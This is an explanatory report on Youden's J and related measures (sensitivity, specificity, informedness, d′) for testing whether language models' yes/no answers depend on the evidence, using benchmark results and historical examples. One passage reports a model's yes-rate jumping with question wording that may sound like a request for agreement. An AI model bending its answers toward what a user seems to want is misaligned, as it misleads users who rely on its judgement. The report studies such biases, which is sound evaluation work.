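# Do a model's yes/no answers follow the evidence? Youden's J and related measures

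## What do sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J measure?

Youden's J is a number that summarises how well a yes/no test separates cases where the right answer is yes from cases where it is no. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It combines sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Researchers now apply the same calculation to language models, the systems behind chatbots. People often ask these models yes/no questions, such as whether an object is in a picture, whether a conclusion follows, or whether a message breaks the rules.

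A yes answer doesn't show why the model gave it. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a baseball game and asked whether it contains a glove. The model may say yes because it has used the evidence, meaning the material that comes with a question and bears on its right answer. Here, the evidence is the picture, which shows a glove. The model may instead rely on its prior that baseball pictures usually have gloves in them, in which case it would have given the same answer without the picture. It may lean toward yes whatever the question. Or it may say yes because the wording suggests that the user wants that answer. If the glove really is there, the answer is correct in all four cases.

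All of these routes occur in practice. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) took questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present in an image, and kept only those where it was. They then used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer was always "no". The rest of the scene was enough for six vision-language models (language models that also take images) to still answer "yes" on 27 to 63 percent of the altered pictures.

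As for habit and deference, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short inferences with words like "probably" and "might". The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes almost regardless of the logic and still got 54.8 percent right. Wording mattered too. When the question changed from "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" to the "not correct" and "not valid" versions, which can sound like an appeal for agreement, the yes answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 23.5 to 84.5 percent. (That may be deference, or it may just be English; more on this below.)

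Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, combines all this in one number. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises its use for this reason in tests of whether a model should act, for example by calling a software tool. A low score can mean that the model fails to distinguish cases that warrant action from those that don't, or that it distinguishes them well enough but acts too rarely or too often.

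### The two-by-two table

Every measure below comes from one small table. Each question has a correct answer, called the label, which the test's makers supply, and an answer from the model. The table shows how many questions fall into each of the four combinations of label and model answer.

| | Right answer is yes | Right answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers yes** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
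| **Model answers no** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

"Positive" here means only "yes". With N for the total number of questions, the definitions are:

| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / N | share of cases whose right answer is yes |
| Yes-rate | (TP + FP) / N | share of all cases on which the model answers yes |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | share of answers that are right |
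| Sensitivity, or true-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | share of yes-cases that get a yes |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of no-cases that get a no |
| False-positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) = 1 − specificity | share of no-cases that get a yes |
| J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | true-positive rate minus false-positive rate |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | (J + 1) / 2 |

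Prevalence, which is easy to confuse with the yes-rate, is a property of the test set, and researchers often choose it. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, give the example of a study with 100 AIDS patients and 100 people without the disease, where prevalence is 50 percent because the researcher picked the participants that way. The yes-rate is a property of the model. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls it the model's label bias and points out that a designer can change it by moving a threshold. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column of the table, so adding more yes-cases of the same kind changes neither.

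A few of these quantities are enough to calculate the rest. On a test with as many yes-cases as no-cases, sensitivity equals accuracy plus yes-rate minus one half. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports accuracy and yes-rate for the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial questions. Before one kind of extra training, accuracy was 0.818 and the yes-rate 0.430, which gives a sensitivity of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.11. Afterwards, accuracy averaged 0.610 and the yes-rate 0.863, so sensitivity rose to 0.97 and the false-positive rate to 0.75. J fell from 0.64 to 0.22, although the change would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only sensitivity.

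### What the values of J mean

J is 1 when every answer is right, and 0 when the model answers yes equally often to yes-cases and no-cases, so that you can't use its answers to tell the two apart. A model that always answers yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and one that always answers no has the reverse, so both have a J of 0. Answering by coin flip also gives an expected J of 0, even if the coin is biased. The small Qwen3 model's J is also close to 0. Averaging the accuracies that Hasan and colleagues report, with equal weight on valid and invalid inferences, gives a sensitivity of 0.938, a specificity of 0.095 and a J of about 0.03.

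Hasan and colleagues prefer to use the lower of sensitivity and specificity, which they call the competence floor. A constant answer has a floor of 0 and a fair coin has a floor of 0.5, while both have a J of 0. This difference is a reason to report the yes-rate next to J, which by design leaves out whether a model leans towards yes or no. On a tool-calling benchmark, Dong and colleagues found two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, hence J of 0.30 and 0.28. One of them seldom called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples.

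J also gives the two kinds of error equal weight. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, compare a medical test with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.80 to one with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98. J is 0.78 for both. If the chance of disease is 50 percent before testing, a negative result lowers it to 2.4 percent on the more sensitive test and 16.9 percent on the other. Whoever uses the answers must decide which error matters more.

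When J is below 0, the model answers yes more often when the truth is no than when it is yes. Such answers still carry information. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that one could repair a systematically wrong classifier by flipping its output. At −1, the flipped answers would all be correct.

J can also fall below 0 without such a reversal. A model with no ability will score slightly below 0 about as often as slightly above it, by chance. Some models also fail to give a usable yes or no. DeepSeek-R1:7B did so on 61.5 percent of the questions from Hasan and colleagues, who count these as errors, and its sensitivity plus specificity minus one is −0.61. Swapping its yes and no answers would not make it accurate, because most of its responses were neither. The two formulas for J agree only when every case gets a yes or a no, so a score that includes many non-answers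 needs a separate count of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the right answer to 80 of them is yes. Model A answers yes every time, regardless of the evidence. Model B uses the evidence, and it correctly answers 70 percent of the questions whose right answer is yes and 90 percent of those whose right answer is no.

The comparison below includes F1, which machine-learning papers often report. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right. In counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

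| | Model A (always yes) | Model B (uses the evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 56 |
| False negatives | 0 | 24 |
| False positives | 20 | 2 |
| True negatives | 0 | 18 |
| Yes-rate | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| J | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Accuracy and F1 both rank Model A, which read nothing, above Model B, which read. Model A scores 80 points on accuracy because the test is mostly yes-cases. Model B loses 24 of those points and gains 18 from the 20 no-cases, for a total of 74. F1 is worse in one respect, because its formula leaves out true negatives. Powers notes that their number can vary freely without changing the score.

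The figure of 0.60 is an estimate. Treating the 80 yes-cases and 20 no-cases as independent samples gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.77, and most of that width comes from having only 20 no-cases. The whole interval is well above 0, which Silveira and colleagues recommend checking before taking a test seriously.

If we count "no" as the positive answer and score the same 100 answers again, sensitivity and specificity swap values. Their sum doesn't change, so J is still 0 for model A and 0.60 for model B. F1 does change. Model A's F1 drops from 0.89 to 0, because it never answers "no", and model B's drops from 0.81 to 0.58. This matters because the choice of positive answer is usually arbitrary. For example, a model that checks messages for rule violations can have either "violating" or "safe" as its positive class. One of Collot and colleagues' requirements for a good measure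 is that it gives the same result either way.

Swapping the labels in this way only re-scores the old answers. Rewording the question so that "no" means what "yes" used to mean makes the model produce new answers, which may not mirror the old ones. Across the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested, accuracy was 71.0 percent on questions beginning "Is it true that…?" and 58.4 percent on the matching questions beginning "Is it false that…?"

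### Two quantities called "sensitivity"

In medicine and in most of machine learning, sensitivity is the true-positive rate, also known as recall. Papers that draw on signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, often use the same word for something else. That theory pictures each case as producing some amount of evidence, with an observer who answers yes when the amount passes a threshold. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the evidence distributions of yes-cases and no-cases, in standard deviations. With two equally spread normal distributions,

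d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. For model B, whose true-positive rate is 0.70, d′ is about 1.81.

The true-positive rate and d′ are both called sensitivity, but a model can score high on the first and zero on the second. If it answers yes on 99 percent of the yes-cases and 99 percent of the no-cases, its true-positive rate is 0.99 and its d′ is zero, because it answers yes equally often in both.

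Papers use "sensitivity" for different measures, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing their numbers. Dong and colleagues use it to mean d′, but on their own test they also use it for the slope of a curve that relates a model's yes-rate to a graded evidence score. *Represented but misread* (2026), which is about telling AI-written texts from human ones, uses it for a d′ derived from how well a model's graded preferences rank the texts. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), it measures how well the probability a model assigned to its answers to factual questions separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than yes-cases from no-cases. In this report, sensitivity always means the true-positive rate, and d′ is called discriminability.

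### The label and the choice of cases

J measures how well a model's yes/no answers match a label. Its formula has no term for evidence, so what a J of 0.60 shows about the model's use of evidence depends on the label and the choice of cases.

The correct answer to a yes/no question is sometimes in doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was scored right on 78.5 percent of the "incorrect" and "invalid" questions mentioned earlier, but on only 17.5 percent of the "not correct" and "not valid" ones. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects closely related negative questions ("don't you agree…?") for measuring bias, because a yes to them can mean agreement or disagreement. If "Is it not correct that she might come?" is read as a request to confirm that she might, the labels on all the "not correct" and "not valid" questions flip, and the same answers would be about 82 percent right. Some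 questions have no agreed label at all. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) deals with moral dilemmas, where one can check whether a model both approves and opposes the same action but cannot compute J without first deciding which answers are right.

The choice of cases matters just as much. On unaltered POPE pictures that contain the object asked about, Lan and colleagues measured yes-rates of 0.99 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which are practically the same sensitivity. When the object was swapped out, the yes-rates were 0.34 and 0.63. With the unaltered pictures as yes-cases and the swapped ones as no-cases, J is about 0.65 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.34 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, assuming that the two sets of pictures are comparable and the edits worked. The swapped pictures lack the object but keep the scene that makes a yes plausible. J begins to separate a model that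 looked for a baseball glove from one that recognised a baseball game only when the no-cases are of this kind.

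## Why can J be read as the share of answers that depend on the evidence?

Taken literally, a J of 0.60 means that a model answers yes 60 percentage points more often when the right answer is yes than when it is no. A stronger reading is that the evidence determined 60 percent of the answers and the model guessed the rest. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce derived the same measure from this stronger reading in 1884, before it was named after Youden, during an argument about tornado forecasts.

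### Peirce's imaginary forecaster

In the spring of 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into one table:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 |

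Finley got 96.6 percent of these forecasts right. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have got 98.2 percent right.

Peirce's reply, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, appeared in *Science* that November. According to Murphy, it rests on two ideas. The first is that two forecasting methods are equally good if, in the long run, they produce the same four numbers in the table. The second is an imaginary forecaster who takes some of his predictions from an infallible source and makes the rest at random. Peirce's score is the fraction of predictions that this forecaster would have to take from the infallible source to reproduce the real forecaster's table.

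The calculation works for any yes/no task. Let J be the probability that the evidence determines the model's answer, in which case the answer is right. Otherwise the model guesses, saying yes with probability g.

When the right answer is yes, there are two ways to get a yes. Either the evidence fixes the answer, or the model guesses and the guess is yes:

true-positive rate = J + (1 − J)g

When the right answer is no, only a guess can produce a yes:

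false-positive rate = (1 − J)g

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves J. Once we have J, the second line also gives the answer bias of the guesses:

g = false-positive rate / (1 − J)

Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a true-positive rate of 0.549, and raised a false alarm on 72 of the 2,752 other occasions, a rate of 0.026. J is therefore 0.523 and g is 0.055. His record matches that of someone who got the answer from an infallible source 52 percent of the time and guessed the rest of the time, saying "tornado" in about one guess in 18. Always forecasting "no tornado" gives a J of 0.

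Meteorologists still use this score, under the names Peirce's skill score, the true skill statistic and the Hanssen and Kuipers discriminant. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, interprets the same number more cautiously. It says the forecasts were 52 percent able to separate the yes-cases from the no-cases, which doesn't assume an infallible source.

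Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted his index to show whether two diagnostic tests differ in how well they tell sick people from healthy ones. He also asked how sure an experimenter can be that the healthy comparison group is healthy, a difficulty that applies to any answer key. Errors in the key lower J. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong in each half of a balanced test, and the errors are unrelated to the model's answers, J shrinks by a tenth. A perfect model would then score 0.90, and the calculation above would count a tenth of its answers as guesses.

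### The mixture in numbers

Model B, from the worked example in the previous section, answered yes on 70 percent of the yes-cases and 10 percent of the no-cases. Its J is 0.60, so its g is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. On this reading its 100 answers divide as follows:

| | 80 yes-cases | 20 no-cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence fixes the answer** | 48 yes | 12 no |
| **Model guesses** | 8 yes, 24 no | 2 yes, 6 no |

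Model B got 74 answers right. The evidence accounts for 60 of them, and the other 14 are lucky guesses.

Now suppose the evidence still fixes 60 percent of the answers but the guesses change. With g at 0.75, the true-positive rate is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90 and the false-positive rate is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. The table below adds the two extremes and gives the yes-rate for a test with equal numbers of yes-cases and no-cases.

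| g | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Yes-rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The yes-rate more than doubles from the first row to the last, while J stays the same. The smallest Qwen3 model had a J of about 0.03 on the inferences from Hasan and colleagues. In the mixture, this corresponds to a model that guesses almost all the time, with 94 percent of its guesses being yes.

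Like the two medical tests that Silveira and colleagues compare, models with the same J can differ in how likely a yes or a no is to be correct. If the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no, a model's yes is correct 87.5 percent of the time when g is 0.25, but only 75 percent of the time when g is 0.75.

*Gold Panning* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2025) uses J to find relevant documents in a long prompt. A document's position in the prompt tends to affect whether a language model cites it, so the researchers estimated, for each position, how often a model cites a relevant document placed there and how often it cites an irrelevant one. The first rate minus the second is that position's J. The researchers then shuffled the documents over several rounds, moving the most promising ones to the positions where J was furthest from zero. After each round, they used both rates to update their estimate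 of whether each document was relevant, because J alone doesn't determine how much a citation should count. The method found the relevant documents with 30 to 65 percent fewer queries than an older method that shuffles at random.

### Fair bets and ΔP

Powers, who named J informedness, derived it by considering gambling. A fair bookmaker sets the odds so that someone who guesses breaks even in the long run, while someone who knows the outcome wins every bet. Informedness measures the gambler's edge. Powers defines it as the probability that a prediction is "informed in relation to the condition" rather than due to chance.

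We can check this on the same 100 questions, 80 of which have the answer yes. At fair odds, a bet on yes wins little and risks a lot, and a bet on no does the opposite. Suppose a correct yes earns 0.625 points and a wrong yes loses 2.5, while a correct no earns 2.5 and a wrong no loses 0.625. This is one set of values that fits the principle, scaled so that perfect answers earn an average of one point per question. Model A, which always says yes, wins 80 × 0.625 = 50 points and loses 20 × 2.5 = 50, so it breaks even. Model B wins 35 points on correct yes answers and 45 on correct no answers, and loses 5 on wrong yes answers and 15 on wrong no answers. It finishes 60 points ahead, or 0.60 per question, which is its J.

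Powers also derives J as the slope of a regression line. If yes is 1 and no is 0, J is the slope of the line that best predicts the model's answers from the right answers. He calls the slope of the line that predicts the right answers from the model's answers markedness. It is how often the truth is yes when the model says yes, minus how often the truth is yes when the model says no. For Finley, tornadoes followed 28 percent of his warnings and 0.9 percent of his forecasts of no tornado, so his markedness is 0.27, about half his J. M. H. Doolittle, who joined the tornado argument soon after Peirce, proposed a score that equals the product of the two slopes, and got 0.142 for the same forecasts.

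Psychologists who study how people judge whether one thing goes with another call this kind of difference ΔP ("delta P"). It is the probability of an outcome when a cue is present, minus its probability when the cue is absent. J is a ΔP in which the cue is that the right answer is yes and the outcome is that the model says yes. Powers reports that ΔP predicts people's judgements of association well, even when several cues compete.

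The label ΔP is risky because its meaning depends on which variable is treated as the cue and which as the outcome. Powers treats the model's answer as the cue, so in his paper ΔP means markedness and J is ΔP′. Collot and colleagues list ΔP as another name for J. For model B, ΔP is 0.60 under one convention and 0.39 under the other.

### What the mixture assumes

Peirce's first idea was that two forecasters are equally good if they produce the same table, however they arrive at it. Finley had no infallible source, only weather maps and presumably some mixture of good and bad hunches about all of his districts. The infallible source is a unit of measurement, somewhat like horsepower, so a J of 0.523 is not evidence that Finley had one.

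The same caution applies to language models. The mixture has two unknowns, J and g, and a test gives two rates, so the mixture fits any table with a J between 0 and 1 exactly. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the mixture. Model B's rates could equally come from a model that says yes to each yes-case with probability 0.70 and to each no-case with probability 0.10. None of that model's answers would be purely informed or purely a guess.

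Asking each question twice can sometimes distinguish these cases. If the evidence fixes the same answers both times and model B guesses the rest afresh, it should answer yes both times on 62.5 percent of the yes-cases. If every yes-case has the same 0.70 chance of a yes, the figure is 49 percent. Repetition doesn't help when a model gives the same answer on every run, because a guess can be as repeatable as an informed answer.

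To read J as a share of informed answers, one has to assume four things:

- An answer that depends on the evidence is always right.
- The evidence fixes the same share of answers on yes-cases as on no-cases.
- Guesses are yes equally often on both.
- Each answer is either fixed by the evidence or independent of it, with nothing in between.

The first assumption fails whenever a model misreads what it has seen. Suppose a model looks carefully at every picture but gets one in five wrong, both when the correct answer is yes and when it is no. Its true-positive rate is 0.80 and its false-positive rate is 0.20, so J is 0.60. Under the mixture, the model would be guessing on 40 percent of the pictures, though every answer depended on the picture.

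The second is doubtful for questions about whether something is there. A model may easily spot a glove when there is one, but be much less able to establish that there isn't one. The two-high-threshold model, a version of the mixture used in psychology, allows for this. Joan Snodgrass and June Corwin used it in 1988 to study recognition memory, where people say whether a word was on a list they studied earlier. Some old words cross a threshold that no new word reaches, and some new words cross a threshold that no old word reaches. If a word crosses neither, the person guesses. Snodgrass and Corwin's indices Pr and Br are J and g under other names, and they rely on old and new words being equally likely to cross their respective thresholds.

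If they aren't, J becomes a weighted average. Write a for the share of yes-cases that the evidence settles and b for the share of no-cases. Then

J = a(1 − g) + bg

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.40, J is 0.70 when g is 0.25 and 0.50 when g is 0.75. J differs only because the model guesses differently, since a and b are the same in both cases. A single test gives two rates, which aren't enough to work out a, b and g, so it can't show that guessing has changed J.

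The third assumption fails if the model's guesses tend to be right. A model that guesses yes for gloves at baseball games and no for gloves in kitchens may score well without using the evidence. Under Powers's definition, its answers would still count as informed, because they carry information about the truth. Whether a model's information came from the evidence depends on how the researchers built the test, which the next section covers. Signal detection theory drops the fourth assumption and replaces the two states with a continuous amount of evidence. In that theory, J changes when a model answers yes more readily.

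### J as a causal effect

We can connect J to the evidence without assuming an infallible source. Suppose a researcher has two versions of each picture, one with a glove and one without, and tosses a coin to decide which version the model sees. Each question then has two answers to consider, the one the model would give with the glove in the picture and the one it would give without it. Since each answer is yes or no, there are four kinds of question.

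| Kind of question | Answer with the glove | Answer without it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the evidence | yes | no | F |
| Always yes | yes | yes | A |
| Always no | no | no | N |
| Answer goes against the evidence | no | yes | R |

The coin toss gives both versions the same mix of questions, apart from chance. The true-positive rate is then F + A, and the false-positive rate is R + A. Subtracting one from the other gives

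J = F − R

This is the average causal effect of the evidence on the answer, or how much more often the model says yes because the glove is there. The evidence adds to this average when it moves an answer in the right direction, subtracts from it when it moves an answer in the wrong direction, and contributes nothing when the answer stays the same.

If no answers go against the evidence, R is 0 and J is exactly the share of questions on which the answer depends on the evidence. The guessing rate g then corresponds to the share of yes among the answers that don't depend on the evidence. These answers count as guesses here even if they aren't random, as when a model says yes to every baseball picture with high confidence.

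If some answers go against the evidence, J understates F, the share that follow it. But F can't be larger than the true-positive rate or the specificity. For model B, F must lie between 0.60 and 0.70, so J is too low by at most 0.10. A J of 0 is sometimes harder to interpret. If the true-positive and false-positive rates are both 1, the evidence changed no answers. If both are 0.50, the evidence may have changed no answers, or it may have changed all of them, half in the right direction and half in the wrong one.

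With a language model, a researcher can often count F and R directly instead of only setting limits. A patient who has had a test can't retake it without the disease, but a researcher can show the model the other version of the picture in a fresh session. If the model's answers vary from run to run, this takes several runs per version.

The causal reading requires that the two versions differ only in the evidence, and that the right answer changes with it. If an image editor removes the glove but leaves a smudge, J measures the effect of the glove and the smudge together. The model doesn't have to be right whenever it uses the evidence, or to be in one of two states. The reading also holds however well informed the model's prior is, because the coin toss breaks the link between the prior and the right answer.

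This causal reading of J depends on assigning the evidence at random, not on the formula. Powers says that his definitions imply no causality, and he warns that the direction in which prediction is stronger need not be the direction of cause. Peirce and Youden could not run such an experiment, because nobody assigns tornadoes or diseases at random. People who test language models often can, because they usually write or choose the evidence themselves. The effect they measure is an average over the questions they chose and the strength of evidence they supplied. For example, a model can have a J of 0.90 when the glove fills half the picture and 0.20 when it is a brown patch in the outfield.

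## What if the model's prior is usually right?

In the baseball example, a coin toss decided whether the model saw a glove, so knowing that baseball pictures usually have gloves couldn't raise its J. Most tests involve no coin toss; their makers collect real documents and pictures and write questions about them. The world is fairly predictable, so a model with good general knowledge can answer many of these questions correctly without using the evidence.

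Suppose a test has 200 questions about news articles, such as "Did the company make a profit last year?", and the right answer to 100 of them is yes. A model ignores the articles and answers from memory, and it is right on 80 percent of the yes-cases and 80 percent of the no-cases. Its true-positive rate is then 0.80, its false-positive rate is 0.20 and its J is 0.60. The evidence determined none of the answers, but under Peirce's mixture this J would mean that it determined 60 percent of them.

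J corrects for a constant bias toward yes or no, but not for a prior that varies with the question. If the model's prior favors a profit for one company and a loss for another, and is mostly right, it separates yes-cases from no-cases just as reading the articles would.

### Crossing the evidence with the prior

A test can show whether a model is reading the evidence or answering from memory only if it includes cases where the evidence contradicts the prior as well as cases where the two agree. Psychologists have long done this with syllogisms, separately varying whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether it is believable. People often accept a conclusion that doesn't follow because they find it believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) traces this work back to Evans and colleagues in 1983.

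In a yes/no test, this gives four kinds of case. The table shows how often an imaginary model says yes to each. The numbers and the algebra after them are illustrative and don't come from a published study.

| | Prior is yes | Prior is no |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence for yes** | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| **Evidence against yes** | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Reversing the evidence changes the yes-rate by 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 when the prior is yes, and by 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 when the prior is no. The evidence effect, E, is the average of these two changes, 0.55. Reversing the prior changes the yes-rate by 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30 when the evidence supports yes, and by 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 when it supports no. The prior effect, P, is the average of these, 0.35.

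Now count an answer as right if the evidence supports it. Let q be the share of cases on which the prior agrees with the evidence, and assume that q is the same among yes-cases as among no-cases. Writing Y(for, yes) for the yes-rate when the evidence is for yes and the prior is yes, and so on, we get

true-positive rate = q · Y(for, yes) + (1 − q) · Y(for, no)

false-positive rate = q · Y(against, no) + (1 − q) · Y(against, yes)

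Subtracting the second line from the first gives

J = q [Y(for, yes) − Y(against, no)] + (1 − q) [Y(for, no) − Y(against, yes)]

The first bracket equals E + P and the second equals E − P, so

J = E + P(2q − 1)

The same model therefore gets very different scores on tests that differ only in how often its prior is right:

| q | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
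| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

J equals E only when the prior is right half the time. The model that ignored the news articles had E = 0, P = 1 and q = 0.8, which gives its J of 0.60. On a test with q = 0.5, its J would be 0. The identity also holds if a user's stated opinion replaces the prior.

We can also calculate E and P from accuracies, which papers report more often than yes-rates. If half of the agreeing cases and half of the conflicting cases are yes-cases, P is the accuracy on agreeing cases minus the accuracy on conflicting ones, and E is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. The imaginary model gets 95 percent of agreeing cases and 60 percent of conflicting cases right, so P is again 0.35 and E is again 0.55.

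*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports accuracies of this kind for 14 models judging whether conclusions followed from their premises. Average accuracy was 10.81 percentage points higher when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted, so P is about 0.11 if the classes were balanced. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 points among the weaker ones.

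### What the usual designs control

Few published tests measure all four yes-rates. The table below compares four common designs and gives the J each would produce for the imaginary model.

| Design | What it controls | J for the imaginary model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the evidence | Nothing by itself, but it shows how far the prior alone gets | 0.80, 0 or −0.80 for q of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 | Whether the model uses evidence when it has some |
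| Reverse the evidence on the same question | The prior, which is the same for both versions | 0.50 if every prior is yes, 0.60 if every prior is no | P, unless the questions cover both priors |
| Use only evidence that contradicts the prior | Credit for a correct prior | 0.20 | Whether a low score comes from a small E or a large P |
| Split an ordinary test by prior and calculate J for each part | How often the prior is right | 0.50 for prior-yes, 0.60 for prior-no | Other differences between agreeing and conflicting cases |

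The last design needs no new material. Researchers ask each question once without the evidence, sort the questions by the answer, and calculate J within each group. But some of the four cells may be nearly empty. With 100 yes-cases, 100 no-cases and a q of 0.9, only 10 no-cases have a prior of yes, so an estimate of the 0.45 in the table would have a margin of error of about ±0.3. Those 10 cases may also be unusual in other ways, for example because the articles describe surprising events in a roundabout style. Reversing the evidence on the same question avoids both problems, but someone has to write or edit the second version.

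### Withholding the evidence

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) removed the images and videos from six benchmarks and asked four models, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1, the same questions. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their original accuracy on average. The paper also trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the benchmark, this model beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and scored more than 10 percent higher than radiologists.

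The size of this problem depends on the domain. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten domains, and 46.1 percent of its questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. The image added from 1.2 percentage points of accuracy in one domain to 77.3 in another. The paper suggests that models learn to ignore images when the question already predicts the answer well in the training data, because a model that uses only the question then makes almost as few training errors as one that also uses the image.

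However, accuracy without evidence includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no test with equal classes, a model that is always right with the picture and guesses at random without it would keep 50 percent of its accuracy. J is better for this comparison because random guessing gives a J of 0 on average.

If a model always gives its prior answer when the evidence is missing, its true-positive rate is q and its false-positive rate is 1 − q. Its J without evidence is then 2q − 1, the factor that multiplies P in the identity. When this J is near 0, answering from the prior adds little to the ordinary J, which is therefore close to E.

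Asadi and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between performance with and without the image. This difference is a poor measure of how much a model uses the evidence. When q is 0.9, the imaginary model has a J of 0.80 without evidence and 0.83 with it, a gain of 0.03. When q is 0.5, the gain is 0.55, and when q is 0.1, it is 1.07. E is 0.55 in all three cases. If the image adds only 1.2 points of accuracy in a domain, the models may be ignoring it, or they may be using it but would usually have been right without it.

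Removing the questions that models can answer without evidence creates the opposite problem. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscopy questions, B-Clean kept 240 of 1,042 questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. One would expect a score this low if the model often repeated its prior answer, because the filter kept only questions on which that answer was wrong.

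In a yes/no test, the same filter would bring q down to 0, where J is E − P. The imaginary model would then score 0.20, which understates its use of evidence by as much as its score at q = 1 overstates it. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are only good for comparing the models used in the filtering. Keeping equal numbers of questions where the prior is right and where it is wrong would give a better estimate of E.

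### Reversing the evidence

When a test reverses the evidence on the same question, as with the two versions of the glove picture, the prior can't favour the right answer in both cases. Dong and colleagues, for instance, asked about a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, which reversed the situation but required the same knowledge.

For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They then asked five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about every original picture. On the altered pictures, where the right answer was always no, their average accuracy was 25.11 percent. These results give a true-positive rate of 1.00, a false-positive rate of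 about 0.75 and a J of about 0.25.

The prior was yes for all of these questions, so they fill only the left column of the crossed table. A model that leaned toward yes could have produced the same two rates. The swapped pictures from Lan and colleagues have this limitation too, since the scene always suggested the object was there. But Vo and colleagues also asked questions that mostly required a number, where leaning toward yes wouldn't produce the expected answer. On altered pictures, the models gave the expected but wrong answer 75.70 percent of the time, which suggests they were following the prior.

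A more extreme result comes from their yes/no questions about optical illusions. Half of the pictures showed a well-known illusion, such as two equal circles that look unequal, and the other half showed a version altered to reverse the right answer. Average accuracy was 50.87 percent overall and 23.74 percent on the altered half, so it must have been about 78 percent on the original half. The two accuracies add up to about 1.02, so altering the picture moved the average yes-rate in the right direction by only about 2 percentage points. The models gave the textbook answer most of the time, but from the overall accuracy alone they might have seemed to be guessing at random.

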